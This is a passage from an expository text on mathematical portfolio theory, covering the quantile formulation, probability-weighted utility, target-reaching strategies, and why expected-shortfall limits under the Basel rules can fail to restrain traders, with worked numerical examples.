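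The quantile formulation is more useful when the objective is not concave in the payoff and the usual methods fail. Suppose an investor follows Yaari's theory with w(½) = 0.6. Each coin ticket is then worth 0.6, but holding half of each pays ½ for certain, which is worth only 0.5. Mixing two equally good payoffs lowers the value, which cannot happen when the objective is concave. The two tickets have the same quantile function G, however, so averaging their quantile functions gives G again and leaves the value unchanged. Rank-dependent utility with a concave u is concave in G for any probability weighting.

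### Reaching 115 from 100

Suppose an investor has 100, wants at least 115 in a year, and cares only about the probability of reaching that target. They can trade in the Black–Scholes market used for the Asian option, where the stock starts at 100 with a drift of 9% and a volatility of 20%, and the bank pays 5%. Keeping all the money in the bank would produce 105.13, so the investor has to take some risk. Buying and holding the stock reaches the target with only 36% probability.

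In the quantile problem, the investor gains 1 at each level p where G(p) is at least 115. An amount between 0 and 115 costs money and gains nothing, and so does anything above 115. The choice at each level is therefore between 115 and 0, and 115 is better when 115λF_ξ⁻¹(1 − p) is less than 1. Since F_ξ⁻¹(1 − p) falls as p rises, G is 0 up to some level 1 − s and 115 above it. The success probability is s, and the budget determines it:

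115 ∫₀ˢ F_ξ⁻¹(v) dv = 100.

In this market, the logarithm of the kernel is normal with standard deviation θ = (0.09 − 0.05)/0.20 = 0.2. The integral equals e^(−0.05) Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − θ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Therefore

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − 0.2) = 100e^0.05/115 = 0.914,

Φ⁻¹(s) = 1.367 + 0.2 = 1.567, and s = 94.1%.

Step 4 puts the payments in the states with the lowest kernel, which have the highest stock prices. The investor receives 115 if the stock ends above 100 × exp(0.05 − 0.02 − 0.2 × 1.367) = 78.4, and nothing otherwise. The investor therefore fails only when the stock price ends in the lowest 5.9% of its distribution. If the investor instead arranged to fail when the stock ended highest, the same 100 would buy a success probability of only 87.8%.

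Browne, and Cvitanić and Spivak, found this all-or-nothing payoff in 1999 using stochastic control. Bernard and colleagues derive it more directly from cost-efficiency, but doubt that investors would like it, since a fall in the stock at the end of the year can wipe out everything. This risk arises because the objective treats 114 as no better than 0. An investor who dislikes the result can require a minimum payment, which constrains G, by putting enough in the bank to cover the minimum and using the rest to try to make up the difference between the minimum and the target.

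| Minimum payment | Receives 115 if the stock ends above | Probability of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 94.1% |
| 80 | 91.8 | 78.1% |
| 100 | 111.8 | 41.8% |

Even with all their money guaranteed, the investor is more likely to reach 115 than by holding the stock.

The payoff without a minimum is hard to produce by trading. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) gives Browne's formula for the stock holding, which starts at about 86% of wealth here. The formula does not include the stock's drift, so an investor who expects 12% a year holds as much stock as one who expects 9%, but is more confident of reaching the target. The holding can become very large near the deadline. With a week to go and half the necessary wealth, the formula requires the investor to borrow until the stock holding is almost 29 times their wealth. *Hedging Goals* (2021) warns that someone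 who adjusts such a position only at intervals can lose far more than the initial investment. It suggests replacing the jump in the payoff with a steep slope, which a pair of call options can provide.

### When the investor distorts probabilities

An investor with rank-dependent utility maximises

∫₀¹ u(G(p)) w′(1 − p) dp.

The factor w′(1 − p) is the weight on the outcome at level p, relative to its probability. Experiments suggest that people typically give too much weight to the best and worst outcomes and too little to those in between.

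Dynamic programming, the standard method for trading problems, finds the best decision at the last date and works backwards. It does not work with distorted probabilities, because it requires today's expected value to equal the average of tomorrow's expected values, and distorted expectations do not satisfy this requirement. The quantile formulation avoids this problem by considering only final wealth, but it assumes that the investor will stick to the plan.

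Another problem appears in a small example with three equally likely states. A unit of money paid out in the good state costs 1/6, in the middle state 1/3 and in the bad state 1/2. The investor has 100 to invest, logarithmic utility, and a weighting function w with w(1/3) = 0.4 and w(2/3) = 0.6. The best outcome then has a decision weight of 0.4, the middle one 0.2 and the worst one 0.4.

| State | Price of one unit | Decision weight | Price ÷ weight | Each state separately | Optimum | Optimum without distortion |
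|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/6 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 240 | 240 | 200 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 0.2 | 1.67 | 60 | 72 | 100 |
| Bad | 1/2 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 80 | 72 | 67 |

If the investor maximises state by state, they buy more in the bad state than in the middle one, because the bad state is cheaper relative to its weight. But the bad state's weight of 0.4 assumes that it brings the worst outcome. With 80 there and 60 in the middle state, the middle state is now the worst, so the weights no longer apply. The solution is to merge the two states, which together have a price of 5/6 and a weight of 0.6. Their price-to-weight ratio is 1.39, and the investor buys 72 in each. This payoff is worth as much to the investor as 116.5 for certain, compared with 110.7 for the payoff of 240, 60 and 80.

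Xu (2014), in *A Note on the Quantile Formulation*, solves the general problem in the same way. The first step is a change of variable. Let t = 1 − w(1 − p), which is the total decision weight on outcomes up to level p, and let Q(t) = G(p). The objective becomes ∫₀¹ u(Q(t)) dt, from which the weighting has disappeared. It reappears in the budget constraint, ∫₀¹ Q(t)H′(t) dt = x₀, where

H(t) = −∫₀^(w⁻¹(1−t)) F_ξ⁻¹(v) dv and H′(t) = F_ξ⁻¹(1 − p)/w′(1 − p).

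H′ is the kernel divided by the relative decision weight, like the ratio in the table. Maximising u(Q(t)) − λQ(t)H′(t) separately at each t gives u′(Q(t)) = λH′(t). This Q is increasing only if H′ is decreasing, which means that H is concave.

If H is not concave, Xu replaces it with its concave envelope δ, the smallest concave function that lies on or above H. The solution then satisfies u′(Q(t)) = λδ′(t), with λ chosen to meet the budget. To see why this works, note that δ and H agree at 0 and 1, so integration by parts gives

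∫₀¹ Q(t)H′(t) dt − ∫₀¹ Q(t)δ′(t) dt = ∫₀¹ (δ(t) − H(t)) dQ(t) ≥ 0

for every increasing Q. Every candidate therefore costs at most as much at the prices δ′ as at the true prices H′. At the prices δ′, the pointwise solution is the best choice, and it is increasing because δ is concave. Wherever δ lies above H, δ is a straight line, so the solution is constant and the integral on the right is zero. The solution therefore costs the same at both sets of prices. Since it is the best choice at the lower prices and is affordable at the true ones, it is also the best choice at the true ones.

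Once δ is known, the calculation no longer needs the weighting function. Xu concludes that the problem is equivalent to a Merton problem with the same utility function and a different kernel, whose quantile function is δ′(1 − t). In the example, this is an ordinary investor's problem with logarithmic utility and a kernel of 0.42 with probability 0.4 and 1.39 with probability 0.6. That investor chooses 240 and 72. Dynamic programming works for the Merton problem, and known results about whether a solution exists and is unique carry over to the original problem. The actual investor then buys Q(1 − w(F_ξ(ξ))) in the actual market.

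The new kernel does not depend on the utility function, so anyone with the weights in the example would want equal amounts in the middle and bad states, however risk-averse they were.

The same merging occurs in the Black–Scholes market with the weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992. As states become more expensive, the relative decision weight grows like a power of one over the remaining probability, while the lognormal kernel grows more slowly than any such power. The ratio of kernel to weight therefore falls towards zero in the worst states. The envelope replaces this falling ratio with a constant, so an investor with logarithmic utility receives the same positive amount throughout those states. This investor exaggerates the chance of disaster and secures a minimum level of wealth, whereas the savings investor accepts a total loss.

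Researchers reached this solution by removing one assumption at a time. Earlier work in continuous time had used the S-shaped utility of prospect theory with undistorted probabilities. *Behavioral Portfolio Selection in Continuous Time* (Jin and Zhou, 2007) allowed distortion, but its explicit solution required the ratio of kernel to weight to rise steadily towards the expensive states, which rules out Tversky and Kahneman's function in the Black–Scholes market. In 2011, Xue Dong He and Xun Yu Zhou relaxed this condition by letting the ratio change direction. Jianming Xia and Zhou then removed it for rank-dependent utility, using a long argument from the calculus of variations. Xu's envelope argument gives the same answer in a few pages.

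Xu also states that the method covers Yaari's theory and cumulative prospect theory. Rüschendorf and Vanduffel (2019), in *On the Construction of Optimal Payoffs*, object that Xu offers no proof. They also object that the method inverts u′, which is impossible when utility is linear, as in Yaari's theory. They solve Yaari's problem separately for payoffs between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. The optimal payoff takes at most three values: a, b and one amount in between. If the investor in the example had linear utility and could receive at most 300 in any state, they would take 300 in the good state and spend the remaining 50 on a payoff of 60 in each of the other states.

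### Gains, losses and unlimited bets

In cumulative prospect theory, the utility function is concave for gains and convex for losses. Jin and Zhou split the problem into three parts. They first fix the set of states in which the investor gains and the sum spent on those gains, and find the best gains. They then find the least painful losses in the other states that finance those gains. Finally, they choose the best set of states and the best sum. Finding the best gains is a rank-dependent problem like the one above. For the losses, convexity makes it attractive to concentrate them, and the best arrangement is the same fixed loss in every losing state.

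The investor therefore gains when the kernel is below some threshold and loses a known amount when it is above the threshold. To pay for the gains, they generally sell a claim that pays out in the bad states, which amounts to borrowing. Rüschendorf and Vanduffel find the same structure without assuming Jin and Zhou's condition on the ratio, as long as an optimum exists.

Often no optimal payoff exists, because the investor can make the objective as large as they like. Jin and Zhou call such a problem ill-posed. In one of their examples, the utility of gains is √x and the distortion is w(p) = p^¼ for probabilities up to one half. They construct a payoff that has a finite price and exceeds x with probability (1 + x)⁻². Its utility exceeds y with probability (1 + y²)⁻². The integral of this probability over y is finite, so the expected utility is too. The distortion changes the probability to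 (1 + y²)^(−½) for large y, which makes the integral diverge, so an investor who overweights small probabilities this strongly would value the payoff above any sum of money.

Losses can cause the same problem when the investor does not distort their probabilities. In the Black–Scholes market without interest, suppose the investor values a gain of x at √x and a loss of x at −2.25√x. A crash that the market prices as if it had a probability of 0.135% has a real probability of about 0.069%. The investor can raise 100 now by promising to pay about 74,000 after such a crash. The gain adds 10 to the investor's valuation, and the possible loss subtracts only about 0.4. By selling larger promises against rarer crashes, the investor can raise this value without limit. Jin and Zhou prove that this happens whenever the utility of gains is unbounded, the kernel is unbounded and the investor does not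 distort the probabilities of losses. A lower bound on wealth prevents it by limiting how much the investor can promise.

Overweighting rare losses is therefore necessary in their model but not always sufficient. *Optimal Portfolio Choice for a Behavioural Investor in Continuous-Time Markets* (2012) adds that the conditions under which Jin and Zhou find a solution are hard to check and have no obvious economic meaning.

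Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan (2025), in *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection*, obtain a simpler condition for investors who trade only once and do not distort probabilities. If the utility of a gain x is x^a and that of a loss x is −x^b, with exponents of at most 1, an optimum exists in every arbitrage-free market exactly when a < b. Limits on VaR or ES do not change this condition. Tversky and Kahneman estimated both exponents at 0.88, so their typical investor does not meet it. The condition would not guarantee an optimum in Jin and Zhou's market, where continuous trading lets an investor confine losses to ever rarer events. Someone who trades once can only enlarge a position, so an optimum exists if the pain of a loss, divided by the pleasure of an equal gain, grows without limit as the amounts increase. A fixed ratio, such as the 2.25 in the crash example, does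 not meet this condition.

### How far the method reaches

Recent work applies the quantile formulation to objectives that do not look law-invariant at first. Chen and Xu (2026), in *α-robust utility maximization with intractable claims*, consider an investor who will also receive a sum from outside the market, such as an inheritance. The investor knows the sum's distribution but not how it is related to the market. Suppose the portfolio pays 60 or 100 and the inheritance is 0 or 50, each with equal chances. In the worst case, the low amounts coincide and the total is 60 or 150. In the best case, each low amount coincides with a high one and the total is 110 or 100. The investor averages the expected utilities of the two cases, with weights that depend on the investor's optimism.

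Both cases depend only on the two distributions, so the objective is law-invariant in the portfolio. An investor who knew that the inheritance would arrive in a boom would care which states the portfolio pays in, but this investor does not know how the inheritance and the states are connected. For a class of exponential utilities, Chen and Xu reduce the search for G to a pair of differential equations that a computer can solve. The optimal portfolio pays nothing in the most expensive states.

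Other papers trade off the average log-return against its risk. The quantile function of the log-return is, apart from constants, the logarithm of G, so the same steps apply. Wei and Xu (2021), in *Dynamic growth-optimum portfolio choice under risk control*, change variables to remove the kernel from the budget, and again finish by taking an envelope. With VaR or ES as the risk measure, the optimal payoff is constant in some states and proportional to the growth-optimal portfolio (the one with the highest expected log-return) in the others. *Dynamic portfolio selection under range value-at-risk with logarithmic returns* (2026) extends the approach to range value at risk, which averages VaR over a band of probability levels.

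The method fails when a constraint applies to particular states. If the savings investor also insists on at least 50 whenever the stock ends below 78.4, no condition on G can express this, because G does not specify the states in which the money arrives. Some problems of this kind can be solved in other ways. Bernard and colleagues maximise the probability of reaching a random target B, and find that the investor should receive B in the states where Bξ, the cost of success relative to its probability, is lowest. Rüschendorf and Vanduffel treat a constraint that fixes the whole dependence between wealth and a benchmark. For concave objectives, a version of the quantile formulation still works, with another variable replacing the kernel.

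*Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (2026) uses stochastic control for a target problem in which a random factor drives both stock prices and the goal, and the deadline may also be random. The optimal stock holding can fall when the stock's drift rises, whereas in the simple problem above it does not depend on the drift.

In an incomplete market, there is no single kernel for the budget constraint, and the payoff in step 4 may not be for sale. Rüschendorf and Vanduffel show that the method still works if some kernel matches the observed prices and investors can buy every payoff that is a decreasing function of that kernel. These conditions hold, for example, if call options trade at every strike price and the kernel depends only on the final stock price.

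Finally, the kernel may have atoms, meaning it takes some value with positive probability. Suppose an investor in the coin market has 0.50 and wants to end with 1. The heads ticket costs 0.40, and the remaining 0.10 is too little to buy success on tails, so the probability of success is 1/2. The quantile problem gives 7/12, because its solution uses the 0.10 to cover one sixth of the tails state. The investor can reach 7/12 only if someone sells, for 0.10, a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands tails and a die shows six.

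Xu's 2013 theorem covers kernels with atoms, provided that such lotteries are available at these prices. Any rule for splitting the tied states then works equally well. Allowing atoms matters for models of market equilibrium, where the kernel is part of the solution, so one can't assume in advance that it has none. It also matters for the Merton problem above, because the new kernel has an atom wherever the envelope is a straight line.

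With ties, the best distribution no longer determines the best portfolio. *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals* (2026) includes a one-period case in which the stock is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount and offers no extra return on average. A household with 80 that needs 100 can bet 20 on a rise or 20 on a fall. Either bet succeeds with probability 1/2, the highest the household can achieve, and a law-invariant objective values the two bets equally.

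## A trader under an expected-shortfall limit

Regulators also use law-invariant figures to restrict what investors may do, and the best-known case is the capital rule for banks' trading losses. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and can absorb losses, and the Basel Committee, in which national bank supervisors agree on common standards, sets a minimum for it. For banks that use their own risk models, the committee's *Internal models approach*, in force since January 2023, bases this minimum on ES at the 97.5% level, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of cases. These banks must calculate ES every day, for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses the approach. The basic calculation covers losses over ten days, and a scaling rule lengthens the period for assets that take longer to sell.

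The rule previously used VaR at the 99% level, which shows where the worst 1% of cases begin but not how bad they are. The Committee proposed the change in May 2012 because VaR does not capture "tail risk", as Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024) recount in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*.

Because ES is law-invariant, a bank can estimate it from past returns. The bank applies each market movement of the past year to today's portfolio and averages the worst 2.5% of the results. With about 250 trading days in a year, that is an average of about six losses. The rules allow overlapping ten-day periods, so all six may include the same bad day. Supervisors compare the model with the bank's actual gains and losses, which is harder for ES than for VaR because they have to check the size of rare losses as well as their number. Law invariance also lets supervisors compare banks that hold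 very different assets.

The capital requirement is not quite law-invariant. For the risks that a bank can model, it is half the ES of the whole portfolio plus half the sum of separate ES figures for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. If a bank's shares always gain exactly what its interest-rate contracts lose, its total value never changes, just like that of a bank that holds only cash. The two portfolios have the same distribution of gains and losses, but the first bank still needs capital because its separate ES figures are positive. The rules also require each bank to calibrate ES to the twelve-month period in which its portfolio would have lost most, chosen from a record that goes back at least to 2007. Two banks may therefore use different periods, and so different reference probabilities.

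### Expected shortfall as a building block

ES is a coherent risk measure, a term Philippe Artzner and colleagues introduced in 1999. A coherent measure ρ is monotone, and adding a sure loss raises it by the amount of that loss. It also satisfies ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so combining two positions does not create risk. Finally, it is positively homogeneous, meaning that ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for every λ > 0, so doubling a position doubles its risk.

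The VaR of two positions combined can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose two independent loans each have a 2% chance of losing 100. At the 97.5% level, each has a VaR of 0, but the chance that at least one fails is 3.96%, so together they have a VaR of 100.

Let ES_s be the average loss over the worst share s of cases. The Basel figure is then ES_0.025, the expected loss is ES₁ and the largest possible loss is ES₀. Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that, on an atomless space and under a mild continuity condition, a risk measure is coherent and law-invariant exactly when it has the form

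ρ(X) = sup ∫ ES_s(X) m(ds), where the supremum is over a set M of probability distributions m on the levels s from 0 to 1.

Each m is a way of averaging ES at different levels, such as half ES₁ and half ES_0.025, and ρ is the highest of these averages.

The proof starts from Freddy Delbaen's earlier theorem that a coherent risk measure of this kind is the highest expected loss over a set of alternative probabilities. Each alternative multiplies each state's original probability by a weight. If ρ is law-invariant, rearranging the weights across the states cannot produce an expected loss above ρ(X). By the Hardy–Littlewood inequality, the rearrangement with the highest expected loss puts the largest weights on the largest losses. So ρ(X) is the highest of a set of weighted averages of the loss quantiles, in which larger losses never have smaller weights. Any such weighting is a mixture of steps,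 each giving weight 1/s to the worst share s of cases and zero to the rest, and the average loss under each step is ES_s. For example, a weight of 20.5 on the worst 2.5% of cases and 0.5 on the others gives half ES_0.025 plus half ES₁.

Different sets M can produce the same risk measure, but Pichler and Shapiro show there is a unique smallest closed one. For ES at a single level, this smallest set contains only that level.

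Kusuoka also proved that ES is the smallest law-invariant coherent risk measure that is never below VaR at the same level. A loss of 1 with probability slightly above 2.5% has a VaR of 1 at the 97.5% level, so ρ must be at least 1 for this loss. But ES_s of the loss is less than 1 whenever s exceeds its probability, so an average can reach 1 only if it uses no levels above that probability. As the probability falls towards 2.5%, M (which we can take to be closed) must therefore contain an average that uses only levels up to 2.5%. ES at each of these levels is at least ES_0.025, so ρ is too. A regulator who wants a coherent, law-invariant capital charge that never falls below VaR at the 97.5% level must therefore charge at least ES at that level.

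### Recovering a bank's probabilities

The Basel standard prescribes the risk measure but not the probability model. Supervisors approve and test a bank's model, but they may not know every probability it contains. Liebrich and Wang show that supervisors could, in principle, work out these probabilities from the reported expected-shortfall figures.

Suppose a regulator wants to know how likely the bank thinks it is that oil will fall by more than 30%. The regulator asks for the ES of a position that loses 1 in this event, A, and nothing otherwise. If P(A) is at most 2.5%, the worst 2.5% of cases contain the whole event, so

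ES = P(A)/0.025 = 40 P(A).

If the probability of A is 2.5% or more, the ES is 1, and the regulator learns only that. The regulator then has to split the event, for instance according to what happens to interest rates at the same time, until each piece has an ES below 1. This is always possible on an atomless space. If three pieces have ES figures of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, their probabilities are 2%, 1.5% and 1%, so the bank assigns a probability of 4.5% to the fall in oil.

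The method works even if the regulator doesn't know the ES level. As the regulator splits the whole state space into smaller and smaller pieces, the sum of the figures rises until it reaches 40, which shows that the bank averages over the worst 1/40 of cases.

Liebrich and Wang extend this idea to other risk figures. They consider all measures under which no position has an expected loss above its reported risk. The smallest measure that lies above all of these, if it exists and is not zero, must be a multiple of P. For ES at 97.5%, it is 40P. Even if nobody knows whether the reported figures are law-invariant, this calculation gives the only probability under which they could be. Two positions with the same distribution under that probability but different reported risks would prove that the figures are not law-invariant. The basic method fails for VaR, which is 0 for a loss on any sufficiently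 unlikely event, so they develop a modified version.

They describe their results as purely theoretical. A regulator would need risk figures for an enormous number of hypothetical positions and would still have to decide whether the recovered probabilities were right. The bank's trading record is little help in checking the probabilities of very rare events.

### Why the limit may not bind

An ES limit can fail even if everyone agrees on P. Baggiani and colleagues give a simple case, in which an investor borrows to buy a bond that may default. Suppose the bond costs 95 and pays 100, or nothing if the issuer defaults, which has a probability of 0.1%. Interest is zero. The investor gains 5 or loses 95, and the ES at 97.5% is

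(0.001 × 95 − 0.024 × 5)/0.025 = −1.

The worst 2.5% of cases include the default, but they also include many cases in which the investor gains 5, and these gains outweigh the loss. By positive homogeneity, a million bonds have an ES of −1 million. However many bonds the investor buys, an ES limit never stops them, though a default would cost 95 million. (The Basel rules have a separate charge for default, but the arithmetic is the same for a trader who sells insurance against a market crash, receiving 5 now for a promise to pay 100.)

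Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, prove a much more general result about traders who care little about the size of a very large loss. A trader who bankrupts a bank may lose a job and a reputation, but does not repay the money. The shareholders of a limited company are in a similar position. The S-shaped utility of prospect theory has the same feature, because it flattens as losses grow. Formally, they assume that for all sufficiently large losses

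u(x) > −c|x|^η, for some c > 0 and some η between 0 and 1.

The trader maximises E[u(X)] subject to a budget C and a limit R on the ES over the worst share s of cases. Because the objective and the limit are both law-invariant, the quantile method applies, and the trader can confine the losses to the states with the highest kernel. Consider a payoff that equals k₂, a large loss, in the most expensive share α of states, and k₁, a gain, in all the others. If α is smaller than s, its ES is

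−[αk₂ + (s − α)k₁]/s.

A trader who uses the whole limit sets this equal to R, which gives

k₂ = −[sR + (s − α)k₁]/α.

As α shrinks, the loss grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, so the ES stays at R. The loss multiplied by its probability, α|k₂|, approaches s(R + k₁), which is finite. The trader's utility from the loss is at least

−cα|k₂|^η = −cα^(1−η)(α|k₂|)^η,

and this tends to zero because α^(1−η) does. The expected utility of the whole payoff therefore approaches u(k₁), as if the loss did not exist.

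To find the price, let κ(α) be the average of the kernel over the most expensive share α of states. With zero interest, a unit of money in those states costs ακ(α) and a unit in all the others costs 1 − ακ(α). Substituting k₂ gives

E[ξX] = k₁ − sκ(α)(k₁ + R).

If the kernel is unbounded, κ(α) grows without bound as α shrinks, so the price falls without bound. The trader can then afford any gain k₁ on any budget, and can bring expected utility as close as they like to the highest value that u can take. The ES limit therefore doesn't reduce the expected utility they can achieve. VaR at the same level is never above ES, so a VaR limit doesn't reduce it either.

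In the following table, the gain and the ES limit are both 100, and the trader's utility is √x for gains and −√|x| for losses. The gain contributes almost 10 to expected utility in every row except the first, where it contributes 9.9. The last column is the average squared loss, a possible alternative measure of risk.

| Probability of loss | Size of loss | ES at 97.5% | Expected utility lost | Average squared loss |
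|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 100 | 0.2 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 4,900 | 100 | 0.07 | 24,010 |
| 0.01% | 49,900 | 100 | 0.02 | 249,001 |
| 0.0001% | 4,999,900 | 100 | 0.002 | about 25 million |

### How expensive a crash has to be

In the Black–Scholes model, the kernel is unbounded whenever the stock's expected return differs from the interest rate. If the expected return is higher, the kernel grows without limit as the final stock price falls towards zero. The theorem therefore applies, and a trader can approach the highest possible utility with a bond and a digital option, which pays one fixed amount if the stock ends above a given level and another if it ends below it.

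However, the kernel grows very slowly. By the price formula, an arbitrarily large gain fits into a fixed budget only if κ(α) reaches about 1/s, which is 40 for the Basel level. In the market used for the savings target, this happens only for outcomes about 18.5 standard deviations below the average. The stock would have to fall from 100 to below 3 within a year, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁶ in the model. No one could pay the loss that the trader would have to promise in such a state, so the theorem, though true, has little bearing on what a trader could do in this market.

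Actual markets may charge far more for protection against a crash than this model implies. In *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, Armstrong and Brigo (2019) study portfolios that cost nothing or less, have an ES of zero or less, and sometimes make a gain. A trader can hold any multiple of such a portfolio without breaching an ES limit. They prove that, in a complete, atomless market, such a portfolio exists exactly when the kernel, scaled to average 1, is at least 1/s with positive probability. In the bond example, the kernel is 50 in default, since the market charges 5 for 100 units of money paid in a state with probability 0.1%. If the bond cost 97 instead of 95, the kernel in default would be 30, and the bond's ES would be positive.

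They also tested the limit with options on the S&P 500 share index that expired in March 2014, using bid and ask prices from five days that February. For each day, they searched for the smallest share s at which such a portfolio existed. This share was never above 0.39% with a volatility model fitted to past returns, and it was below 0.01% on all five days with a model fitted to the option prices. A portfolio that passes an ES test over the worst 0.39% of cases also passes over the worst 2.5%, so an ES limit at the Basel level would have failed every time.

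This is better evidence than the Black–Scholes calculation, because it uses real prices and does not assume a complete market. But it depends heavily on the probability model. Two simulations of the same model for the same day gave smallest shares of 0.19% and less than 0.01%. The second model was not meant to be a realistic forecast, and the portfolios found with it exploit small differences between the model and the quoted prices. A bank that acted on them might be trading on errors in its own model. This would still be a problem for the regulator, because the ES limit would use the same model and would not stop the trade.

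Without options, the limit works much better. Armstrong and Brigo show that when a trader can hold only assets with normally distributed returns, an ES limit at 99% fails only if some portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of at least 2.67 over the investment period. At 97.5%, the threshold is 2.34. The stock in the Black–Scholes example has a Sharpe ratio of 0.2 over one year. Baggiani and colleagues find similar thresholds for a wider class of distributions, so they do not conclude that ES is unsuitable in every market.

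A trader can create an option-like payoff by continually adjusting a holding of the stock, so a limit on final wealth alone does not rule out such payoffs. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, therefore apply the limit continuously, to the loss that the current holding could cause over a short period. This is closer to the daily calculation that Basel requires. If a trader in the Black–Scholes example has a ten-day ES limit of 1 million, their formula caps the stock holding at about 11 million. This stops the trader from building the enormous position needed to produce a rare, enormous loss. But the limit fails again if the trader can also buy and sell options, because the trader can hold options that cause a large loss only in very rare cases and replace them as they expire.

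### A limit on expected utility

Armstrong and Brigo blame positive homogeneity. If a position has an ES of zero or less, every multiple of it does too, so the limit permits the position at any size, even a ruinous one. Regulators like positive homogeneity because it treats banks in proportion to their size, but Armstrong and Brigo argue that larger banks should face stricter standards, since they should be able to manage risk better.

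Herdegen and colleagues make this criticism precise. They call a risk measure sensitive to large losses if any position that can lose money becomes unacceptable (has risk above zero) once it is large enough. A positively homogeneous measure gives every positive multiple of a position the same sign, so it can have this property only if it makes every position with any chance of loss unacceptable. Among coherent risk measures, only the largest possible loss, ES₀, has this property. By Kusuoka's theorem, a regulator can combine ES at different levels in many ways, but no other combination has it.

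A regulator could ignore gains and count only losses in ES. Each bond would then contribute 0.001 × 95/0.025 = 3.8, and a limit of 100 would allow at most 26 bonds. This works for the bond because its default cannot be divided into rarer events, but it fails when the kernel is unbounded. The limit then allows α|k₂| to be as large as sR, and selling these losses brings in sRκ(α), which has no upper bound. To prevent this, the regulator has to penalise a loss more than in proportion to its size.

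Armstrong and Brigo's proposed remedy is a floor on expected utility, calculated with a concave function that the regulator chooses. One such function is zero for gains and −|x|^γ for losses, with γ above 1. If γ is 2, the floor is a limit on the average squared loss. In the table, this average rises from 1,600 to about 25 million while ES stays at 100, so any such limit eventually stops the trader.

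A short calculation shows how much the trader can still raise. Let Z be the loss, or zero if there is a gain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the price of the losses satisfies

E[ξZ] ≤ √E[ξ²] × √E[Z²].

In the Black–Scholes example without interest, √E[ξ²] is about 1.02. If the regulator limits the average squared loss to 10,000, the trader can raise at most 102 by selling losses, however rare they are. For a general γ, the amount is bounded if E[ξ^(γ/(γ−1))] is finite. This holds in Black–Scholes for every γ above 1, so even a mild penalty for larger losses is enough. When the condition fails, the trader can again raise unlimited sums. In a market with finitely many assets and no trading costs, the two authors show in their 2019 paper that a floor of this kind fails only if there is a true arbitrage, a chance of profit at no cost and no risk of loss.

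Another law-invariant remedy is a limit on the entropic risk measure, log E[e^(−X)]. Baggiani and colleagues show that it gives a one-period investor an optimal portfolio in every arbitrage-free market, even with S-shaped utilities for which an ES limit is not enough. If we measure money in hundreds, the entropic risk is negative for five of the bonds, which together gain 0.25 or lose 4.75, but positive for six. A limit of zero would therefore stop the investor at five. *ρ-arbitrage and ρ-consistent pricing for star-shaped risk measures* (2022) proposes another remedy, Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, which is close to ES but responds strongly to large losses.

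The ES limit fails because rare losses enter ES only in proportion to their size, and gains can offset them. Law invariance is not the cause, since all these figures depend only on the distribution of X.

But the remedies share the statistical weakness of ES. If a loss has a probability of 0.01% a day, there is a 90% chance that a record of 1,000 days contains no example of it. A bank that estimates risk directly from such a record gives the loss a probability of zero, so a floor on expected utility permits the trade just as an ES limit does, however heavily the utility function penalises the loss.

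### Losses in the most expensive states

Neither limit depends on the states in which the losses occur. Suppose two banks each have a 0.1% chance of losing 4,900. One loses the money in a market crash, where the kernel is 50, and the other in a computer failure unrelated to the market, where the kernel is 1. If their other gains and losses have the same distribution, both banks have the same ES and the same expected utility. But insurance would cost 245 for the first loss and 4.90 for the second.

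A trader under a law-invariant limit has an incentive to place losses in a crash, because selling the same distribution of losses there raises more money. Under a limit on the average squared loss, the trader raises the most by making the loss in each state proportional to the kernel. This limit therefore reduces the losses but leaves the largest ones in the most expensive states. Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro found in 2001 that a VaR limit can also lead investors with ordinary risk-averse utility to reduce their losses in some states in exchange for larger losses in the most expensive ones. Credit ratings that depend only on the probability of default or the expected loss likewise don't reflect whether losses fall in expensive states.

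A regulator could instead limit the price of insuring all of a bank's losses, E[ξZ]. This price is not law-invariant under P, and it would differ between the two banks. The limit would also directly cap what a trader can raise by selling losses, even if the kernel is unbounded. But the regulator would have to know the price of money in very rare states, and few contracts that pay only in such states trade often enough to reveal it.

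## A put option and an insurance policy: when the state in which money arrives matters

Many investors buy protection against a market crash, even though it is expensive because claims to money in a crash are expensive. They usually buy a put option, which lets them sell a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a given date. In the Black–Scholes market used earlier for the savings target (share price 100, drift 9%, volatility 20%, interest 5%), a one-year put with a strike of 100 pays (100 − S_T)⁺, the amount by which the share ends below 100, or nothing if it ends higher. Bernard prices this put at 5.57 and reports that another payoff with the same distribution costs only 3.14.

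Bernard, Boyle and Vanduffel (2014), in *Explicit Representation of Cost-Efficient Strategies*, derived the cheaper payoff from the general formula F⁻¹(F_S(S_T)). It is

(100 − a/S_T)⁺, with a = S₀² exp(2(μ − σ²/2)T) ≈ 11,503.

The median final share price is 107.25, and the constant a is its square. Replacing S_T with a/S_T reflects the price in this median, which swaps 80 and 144, for example. The logarithm of the share price is normally distributed and therefore symmetric about its median, so a/S_T has the same distribution as S_T. A put on a/S_T therefore has the same distribution as a put on the share.

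| Share ends at | Put pays | Cheaper payoff pays | Share plus put | Share plus cheaper payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 107 | 0 | 0 | 107 | 107 |
| 144 | 0 | 20 | 144 | 164 |
| 192 | 0 | 40 | 192 | 232 |

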